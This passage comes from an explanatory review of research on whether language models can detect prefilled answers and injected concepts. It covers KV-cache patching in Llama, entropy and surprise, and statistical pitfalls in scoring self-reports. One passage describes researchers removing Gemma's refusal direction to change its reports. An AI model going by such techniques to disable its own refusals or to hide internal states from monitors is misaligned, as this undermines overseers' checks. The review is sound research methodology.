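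For the second manipulation, Asvin G. and Lindsey used the five topics where a prefill of 4 to 15 tokens reliably triggered detection. Before patching, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The patch reduced this to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for chemical elements.

These are small samples from one model, but the results in the two directions support each other. If the patch only disturbed Llama's processing, it might cause false detections by making Llama more likely to report a detection in general, but it would be much harder to explain why true detections disappeared. The verdict seems to depend on whether the entries at the user's tokens match the answer.

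The timing of the patch fills one of the gaps in the Claude experiment. The patch could change the verdict even when the researchers applied it after the answer, just as Llama began its analysis. This left the activations over the answer unchanged, including any signal of surprise at the prefill. So Llama must make at least part of the comparison when it is about to give a verdict, instead of storing a verdict as it reads.

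Llama's stated reasons may be little help in understanding this comparison. The system prompt listed signs to look for, such as an abrupt change of style or an opening in someone else's voice. In an example without a patch, Llama correctly detected a prefill in an answer about a colour, citing a phrase more poetic than its usual tone. But a late patch can reverse the verdict without changing the answer's style.

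### Recognition without a report

As the previous section described, a model's predictions have lower entropy when it reads its own answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition. In models with about 70 billion parameters, the entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The effect may come from post-training. In OLMo 3 32B, supervised fine-tuning produced it only for text in the assistant's turn, and preference training then extended it to text in the user's turn and text with no chat format.

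Entropy also rises when a prefill departs from the model's likely choice of topic. After the open prompt, Llama usually settled on the same few topics, and in 50 answers to each prompt its choices were much more concentrated than the base model's. Asvin G. and Lindsey then compared the same haggis prefill after both prompts. In all eight topics, Llama continued with higher entropy after the open prompt, where the prefill conflicted with its likely choice, than after the prompt that asked for that topic. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the abstract and the figure's caption both report higher entropy after the open prompt.) The base model's entropy was lower after the open prompt.

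They interpret the higher entropy as a reaction to a broken plan. But the two prompts also differ in how much they leave open, and a more open prompt might lead to less certain answers whatever the prefill is. Prefilling Llama's favourite food after the open prompt would be a useful control. If the plan matters, entropy should be lower than with haggis.

Part of the explanation for implicit recognition involves surprise. The surprise of a token to which the model gave probability $p$ is

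$$S = -\ln p,$$

so a token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of about 3 nats. Entropy, $H$, is the surprise that the model expects on average. Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added a single token that was more or less likely, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

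The first term means that a token more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what comes next. The slope $a$ was similar for the base model and the chat model, but $\beta$ was strongly negative only in the chat format. In that format, entropy falls even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. When a model reads its own sampled text, the tokens are about as surprising as expected, so its uncertainty can keep falling. Text from elsewhere tends to be more surprising and to raise the uncertainty again.

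Llama also represents surprise internally, and this representation affects its predictions. Asvin G. and Lindsey averaged Llama's activations at different levels of surprise and steered the model towards each average. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of its output, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. Entropy had its own representation, which was just as easy to read from the activations, but steering along it had almost no effect. In chat, steering across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by 0.04 nats. A probe can therefore accurately read a quantity from a representation that has little effect on that quantity.

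### Separating the report from the entropy

Surprise might also drive the explicit verdict, since a prefill about haggis is surprising when Llama was going to choose pizza. To test this, Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of the patch into two parts. At each layer, they computed the output of attention with the original entries and again with the patched ones. They then divided the difference:

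$$o_{\text{patched}} - o_{\text{original}} = d_{\text{surprise}} + d_{\text{rest}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{surprise}}$ is the part that lies along the directions representing entropy and surprise, and $d_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else. Adding only $d_{\text{surprise}}$ to the unpatched output did not change the verdict, while adding only $d_{\text{rest}}$ changed it as much as the whole patch did.

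They conclude that explicit reports about prefills use a different mechanism from implicit recognition. Perplexity, which is closely related to entropy, accounts for most of models' preference for their own text, but Ackerman and Panickssery found that it predicted explicit claims of authorship poorly. Separate mechanisms could explain this difference. The conclusion also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that flagging a prefill and drifting away from it depend on different cues.

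The experiment shows that the patch can change the verdict without the surprise directions. It is weaker evidence that surprise never affects the verdict, because $d_{\text{surprise}}$ may have been small. The researchers used 16 sets of up to 40 averages. These can span at most 640 of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama's residual stream, so most of an arbitrary change would fall outside them. There is also little reason to expect that replacing the user's message after the answer is complete would change how surprising the answer was.

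Showing a complete double dissociation still requires measuring whether steering Llama's representation of surprise over the answer changes the verdict, and whether $d_{\text{rest}}$ changes the entropy of the continuation. If surprise affected only the entropy and $d_{\text{rest}}$ affected only the verdict, the case for two mechanisms would be much stronger.

Memorised text provides separate evidence that low entropy isn't enough to make a model claim it wrote something. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) asked the same Llama model whether it had written various short texts. The model assigned a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own summaries of news articles. For well-known passages, such as Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, the probability was near zero, although the model's entropy when reading them was very low.

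Entropy and explicit claims aren't unrelated, though. G. also had Llama write summaries as 22 different characters and then asked it, in its ordinary role as an assistant, whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. For each character $p$, he calculated

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p),$$

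which is how much more uncertain Llama was when it read the text as the assistant than when it read it as the character. This gap had a correlation of −0.81 with the claims of authorship. The same measure failed when Llama judged the texts while playing a distinctive character itself. How much more certain it was than the ordinary assistant would have been then predicted its claims better.

These correlations don't contradict the patching result. A pirate's vocabulary could raise the entropy and separately lead Llama to deny writing the text. Also, G. tested whether the model would recognise a piece of writing out of context, whereas the patching experiment tested whether a model would report that someone had inserted the start of an answer in the current conversation.

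### An intention or another prompt's words

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the patched entries as Llama's stored intention to write about haggis. But those entries come from a prompt that contains the word "haggis", so they may encode the user's request as well as that intention.

This is a serious problem because Llama can read the user's message only through its stored keys and values. After the patch, the transcript still shows "Think of a food", but Llama's later tokens can no longer attend to those words. They can recover them only from traces in the tokens that the researchers left alone, such as those of the answer. In effect, the user has asked for a description of haggis. A model with no stored intentions that only checked whether the answer suited the question would give the same verdicts as Llama did, because an essay on haggis suits that request far better than an essay on pizza.

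KV patching can therefore change the text that the model effectively reads without changing any visible token. The result shows that Llama uses the stored record of the user's message when it gives its verdict, but not which part of that record matters.

The paper's appendices contain the prompts, two transcripts without patches, and further analyses of entropy and surprise, but no control for this problem. The simplest control would be to apply the patch and ask Llama to repeat the user's message. The table shows how to interpret the answer.

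| Message Llama repeats under the patch | Verdict | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Describe haggis | Changes | Llama could be using the wording, an intention or both |
| Think of a food | Changes | The literal wording can't be the whole explanation |
| Think of a food | Stays the same | The patch gives no evidence of a stored intention |

With the whole message patched, the first outcome is by far the most likely. Reading the analyses that Llama writes under the patch would also be useful. If they mention that the user asked about haggis, the patch has carried over the request, and that mention becomes a surface cue for the verdict that follows.

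This objection applies less to Lindsey's experiment on Claude, because he added one direction to the activations instead of replacing the whole record, and he checked whether the model could still copy the sentence. But injected vectors are artificial, whereas Llama produced each patched entry by processing a real prompt as usual. The copying check is also limited, because a model could copy the sentence from early layers while later layers represented bread as part of the sentence's meaning.

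Llama could use the topic in its stored record without representing that topic as its own plan. Similarly, the injected concepts in *Latent Introspection* could persist in the stored record without the model recognising them.

Both food prompts end with "and explain why you find it interesting", so a researcher could improve the test by patching only the entries for those words. The patched positions would hold the same tokens in both prompts, and the record of "Think of a food" would remain available. If Llama could still repeat the original message but its verdict changed, the cause would have to be something it had computed from the prompt and stored in the patched entries.

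That could still be a record of the topic and not a plan. To test this, the researcher could keep the user's message identical and take the patched entries from two runs with different system prompts of equal length. One prompt would tell Llama to choose haggis if asked for a food, and the other to choose anything except haggis. Both would mention haggis, but only the first should make Llama intend to write about it. The researcher would then patch the entries for the user's tokens from each run into a conversation with neither instruction and a prefilled answer about haggis. If both patches made Llama accept the prefill, a trace of the topic would be enough to explain the result. If only the first did, that would be much better evidence that Llama consults what it had intended to say.

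## Scoring the reports and judging a result

Even a well-controlled injection or patch can give a misleading result if researchers score the replies badly. They have to decide what counts as a success, which replies to leave out, whether to score the model's words or its probabilities, and which settings to report.

### What counts as a success

Lindsey combined coherence, correct naming and the order of detection and naming into a single success rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports detection separately from what it calls the introspection rate, the share of injected trials on which the model detects the injection and names the concept. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection rose by 53 percentage points, but the introspection rate rose by less than 20, from 4.6% to 24.1%.

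The choice of measure can even reverse a comparison. Macar and colleagues scored several versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, including the two below.

| Version of OLMo | Detection rate minus false positive rate | Detects and names the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Official version after preference training | +9.8 points | 3.5% |
| Version trained further on good answers only | −13.5 points | 4.6% |

The second version reported an injected thought more often without an injection than with one, yet it gave correct reports at least as often as the first version did. A model that often outputs "yes" will sometimes name the right concept, because the injection makes the word for that concept more likely. The share of correct reports therefore means little without the false positive rate.

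Lindsey compared models by subtracting the false positive rate from the success rate, but a success requires naming the right concept, while a false positive requires only a claim of detection. Suppose a model claims to detect a thought on 60% of injected trials and 30% of control trials, and names the right concept on 20% of injected trials. It clearly responds to injections, but its net score is −10 points. So the fact that none of Lindsey's base models had a net score above zero doesn't by itself show that they couldn't detect injections. Macar and colleagues provide better evidence that the base version of Gemma couldn't. They compared how often it claimed detection with and without an injection, and found a rate of about 40% in both conditions.

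Small details of the grading rules matter too. Lindsey's instructions accept a reply in which the model says it is "being drawn to the idea of" the injected word. A model that only had an urge to say "bread" could write that, and his fourth criterion was meant to exclude this case.

### Checking the judge

Lederman and Mahowald's main experiment had almost 88,000 injected trials, too many for people to read, so like most researchers in this field, they used another model as the judge. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, received each reply along with the injected word and classified whether the reply was coherent, whether it contained a claim of detection, and which concept it named. The judge was sometimes too permissive, so when Lederman and Mahowald tested what happens if the injection stops early, they counted literal mentions of the word instead.

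The best check is to have people grade a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Simple agreement can be misleading here. If 20% of replies are successes, a judge that calls everything a failure will agree with a perfect human grader 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives each verdict. The judge that calls everything a failure has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

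*Did I See It or Think It?* reports an audit of this kind on 307 pairs of concepts and answers. Two model judges had kappas of 0.93 and 0.95 against the human labels, and exact word matching had 0.92. The study's main method, which picks the concept closest in meaning to the answer, was more lenient and had only 0.65. Even so, Gemma's success rate was similar across methods, at 34.7% by the main method, 31.3% by exact matching and 33.3% by one of the judges. Methods can produce similar totals while disagreeing about individual replies, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

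Checking a model judge against a second model costs less than checking it against human graders. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide whether a model had abandoned the position in an inserted text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with it closely (a kappa of 0.917). But two models can share a weakness, such as accepting anything loosely related to the target word. Researchers can test for this by grading each reply against a concept from another trial. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, the judge counted no successes in 150 trials graded this way. For questions about authorship, Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by making the model end its answer with "me" or "not me", which a simple program can read.

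### Leaving out incoherent replies

Strong injections often make a model's replies incoherent. Lindsey counted incoherent replies as failures, while Lederman and Mahowald removed them before calculating detection rates. In a made-up example, a researcher injects a concept in 1,000 trials, 50 replies are coherent, and 15 of those claim detection. The detection rate is 1.5% if incoherent replies count as failures and 30% if they are removed.

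Removing incoherent replies is reasonable if the question is what a model reports while it still works normally. But this may leave a different set of concepts at each layer, so the detection rate can change between layers even if the model's ability stays the same. Researchers should give the share of coherent replies and calculate the detection rate with and without the incoherent ones.

### Sampled answers and token probabilities

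A sampled answer is one random draw from the model's probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 30%, the model will usually say "no", though the same activations will occasionally produce a "yes". Reading the probability directly removes the sampling noise and can reveal effects too small to appear in the answers.

In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), a blog post that preceded *Latent Introspection*, Theia Vogel injected "cat" into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first two messages, then asked whether it detected a thought. The model answered no, but the probability of "yes" had risen from 0.150% to 0.522%. Injecting "bread" raised it only to 0.193%.

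To check for yes-bias, Vogel injected the same concepts and asked factual questions whose answer is no. Injecting "cat" raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.001% to 0.005%. The increase is small in absolute terms, but it multiplies the odds by about five, compared with about 3.5 on the detection question. A general push towards "yes" could therefore explain the original result.

However, she ran those factual questions with a long prompt that included the document arguing that models can introspect. With that prompt, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" on the detection question from 0.757% to 53.1%. This multiplies the odds by about 150, which a fivefold push toward "yes" can't explain. The yes-bias control therefore supports the result with the document, but not the much smaller result without it.

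#### Reading the layers before the answer

To choose a word, a transformer normalises the residual stream after the last layer and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a logit for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to the residual stream at an earlier layer $l$:

$$\text{logits}^{(l)} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\big(h^{(l)}\big).$$

Using Lindsey's 50 concepts, Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to coherent trials in which Qwen or Llama had denied an injection. At each layer, they divided the total probability of different forms of "yes" by the total for forms of "no". In the middle layers, this ratio was far higher than on trials without an injection, and it fell again in the late layers. The main text often gives the increase as 10- to 1,000-fold, but an appendix gives it as million- to trillion-fold, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

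They also ran this analysis on the simple questions that the models normally answer with "no" (18 for Qwen and 19 for Llama), injecting the ten concepts that each model had detected most often. If those detections had come from a general push towards "yes", these concepts should have shown it most clearly, so this is a fairly strict control. At most layers, injection left the ratio at or below its usual value. This result doesn't rule out a tendency to accept the researcher's story about injected thoughts. Applying the logit lens to the questions about hands and the cow would test that.

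#### Why a raised probability is not yet a report

A self-report is the answer a model gives when asked, and in these trials the answer was "no". The raised ratio is good evidence that the injection left a trace that could favour "yes", but a probe can also find traces that never affect a model's answers.

The ratio can also exaggerate how close the model came to saying "yes". In the middle layers, most of the probability may belong to unrelated tokens. If the probability of "yes" rises from one in a billion to one in a million while that of "no" stays the same, the ratio rises a thousandfold, but "yes" is still extremely unlikely.

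A drop in the probability of "yes" in the last layers doesn't show that the model is hiding something it detected, because those layers might be correcting a premature answer rather than suppressing a true one. Vogel found that "yes" became more likely from about layer 52 to layer 62 even without an injection, though less so than with one, and that its probability fell sharply in the last two layers in every condition she tested. Researchers have to intervene to tell suppression from correction, as Macar and colleagues did when they removed Gemma's refusal direction.

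### How much could be chance

Papers often report uncertainty as the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of trials. When a model gives no false positives, $\hat p$ is 0 and so is the standard error, which wrongly suggests that the true rate is known exactly.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed one:

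$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{k^2}{2n} \pm k\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{k^2}{n}},$$

with $k = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. When there are no false positives, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to $k^2/(n + k^2)$, or about $3.84/(n + 3.84)$.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 false positives in 30 trials | 0% | 0% to 11% |
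| 0 false positives in 100 trials | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| 3 false positives in 972 trials | 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.9% |
| 10 successes in 50 trials | 20% | 11% to 33% |

The quick rule $3/n$ gives slightly lower limits of 10% for 30 trials and 3% for 100, because it is a one-sided limit.

Lederman and Mahowald ran 30 control trials for Qwen, and Lindsey ran 100 for his production models. The third row, from *Did I See It or Think It?*, shows that a few false positives in a large sample can be more reassuring than none in a small one.

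The difference between 10 successes in 50 and 0 false positives in 30 is unlikely to be chance, even though the intervals overlap slightly. If injection had no effect, all ten "yes" answers would fall among the 50 injected trials only about 0.6% of the time. Thirty control trials can be enough to show that injection affects the reports, but they can't show that a model almost never gives a false report.

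Both calculations assume that the trials are independent. Repeated trials with the same concept aren't independent, since Gemma detected some concepts almost every time and others never. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports a success rate of 32.1% over 750 trials, five for each of 150 concepts. Independent trials would give an interval of about 29% to 36%. The published interval is 26.0% to 39.2%, about as wide as 190 independent trials would give. Testing new concepts is therefore more useful than repeating old ones for learning how well a model detects injections in general.

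Running 100 control trials with one prompt measures the false positive rate only for that prompt. Those trials would not have shown that "Trial 30" makes Gemma report apples.

### A better detector or a readier "yes"

Signal detection theory assumes that each trial gives the model some amount of evidence and that the model says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence on injected and control trials, measured in units of its spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. With hit rate $H$ and false positive rate $F$,

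$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(16\%) \approx -1$. A positive $c$ means that the model is reluctant to say "yes".

The invented results below show two ways in which a model's hit rate could rise from 31% to 69%.

| Model (invented) | Hits | False positives | Balanced accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
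|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 7% | 62% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Readier to say "yes" | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Better at detecting | 69% | 7% | 81% | 1.97 | 0.49 |

Balanced accuracy improves in both cases, although the readier model is no better at detection than the original. Balanced accuracy can also hide differences between models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models that had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 at deciding when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

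This theory describes language models fairly well. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the effect of changing a model's response bias in 14 comparisons where no condition reached an extreme. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, but $d'$ shifted reliably in only three.

In the refusal experiment on Gemma, removing the refusal direction raised hits from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues describe this as an improvement in detection. Afterwards, $d'$ was $0.353 + 1.454 \approx 1.81$, but the original model would have had the same $d'$ if its true false positive rate had been about 0.12%, or one in 850. Ruling out a rate that high with the Wilson interval would take more than 3,000 control trials without a false positive. So removing the direction may only have lowered the threshold for answering "yes", without making Gemma better at detection.

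A false positive rate of 0% makes $d'$ infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of trials when calculating both the hit rate and the false positive rate. If there are no false positives, the corrected $d'$ depends partly on the number of control trials. For example, 10 hits in 50 trials give a $d'$ of 1.3 with 30 control trials and 1.8 with 100.

The formula also assumes that the evidence varies equally on injected and control trials. This assumption is doubtful because Gemma's detection rates vary so much between concepts, and a $d'$ calculated over all concepts could change when only the threshold moves. If researchers record the logit difference between "yes" and "no" on every trial, they can instead calculate the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

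### Choosing the best setting after the fact

Researchers usually try many combinations of layer and strength and report the best one. Suppose the true success rate is 12% at each of 20 combinations, and a researcher runs 50 trials at each. The best combination will show about 21% on average, because the researcher has picked the luckiest result. The Wilson interval doesn't correct for this, since it assumes the combination was chosen in advance.

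The solution is to choose the setting on some concepts and measure the effect on others. *Did I See It or Think It?* used 50 concepts to choose among seven layers and five strengths for each model, then tested the chosen setting on 100 new concepts. Gemma's success rate was 38% on the first group and 33% on the second. With so few concepts, the five-point gap could easily be chance, but 33% is a better estimate than the combined figure of 34.7%, which includes the trials used to choose the setting.

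The same inflation probably affects Lindsey's figure of about 20% for Opus 4.1. He later kept the best layer and a strength of 2 while testing five new lists of 50 words, such as countries and verbs. Opus succeeded with some words from every list, so the original result wasn't just luck. (A few words, including "peace" and "mirrors", were also in his first list.)

Choosing the setting with the highest rate inflates the result less as the number of trials grows. Macar and colleagues also chose the layer and strength this way, but with 500 concepts and 100 trials each, luck could have added very little. Their result still describes Gemma at its best setting rather than a typical one.

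The same problem arises when researchers try more than one starting point for a patch, as Asvin G. and Lindsey did. If a patch had a 20% chance of changing the verdict at each of five starting points for unrelated reasons, it would do so at least once for about 67% of topics. Researchers should therefore choose the starting point beforehand.

New concepts don't help if the researchers chose the prompt because it worked. They should also settle the wording, the grading rules and the reasons for excluding trials before the final test.

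### A checklist for published claims

| Question to ask | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|
| Could someone with only the transcript give the same answer? | Treating a good reading of the text as access to an internal state |
| Did the control question match the original in format, plausibility and initial confidence? | Treating an effect of the prompt as detection |
| Do hits and false positives follow the same rule? | Comparing correctly named concepts with bare claims of detection |
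| Did the researchers check the judge against people and against the wrong concepts? | Counting loosely related answers as correct |
| What is the detection rate when incoherent replies count as failures? | Generalising from the few replies that survived a strong injection |
| Did the model say it, or did researchers find it in the probabilities? | Calling a trace of the injection a report |
| How many control trials were there, and with how many prompts? | Reading "0% false positives" as "never" |
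| Did $d'$ rise, or only the hit rate? | Mistaking a readier "yes" for better detection |
| Did the researchers choose the layer, strength and timing on separate trials? | Reporting the luckiest setting as the typical effect |
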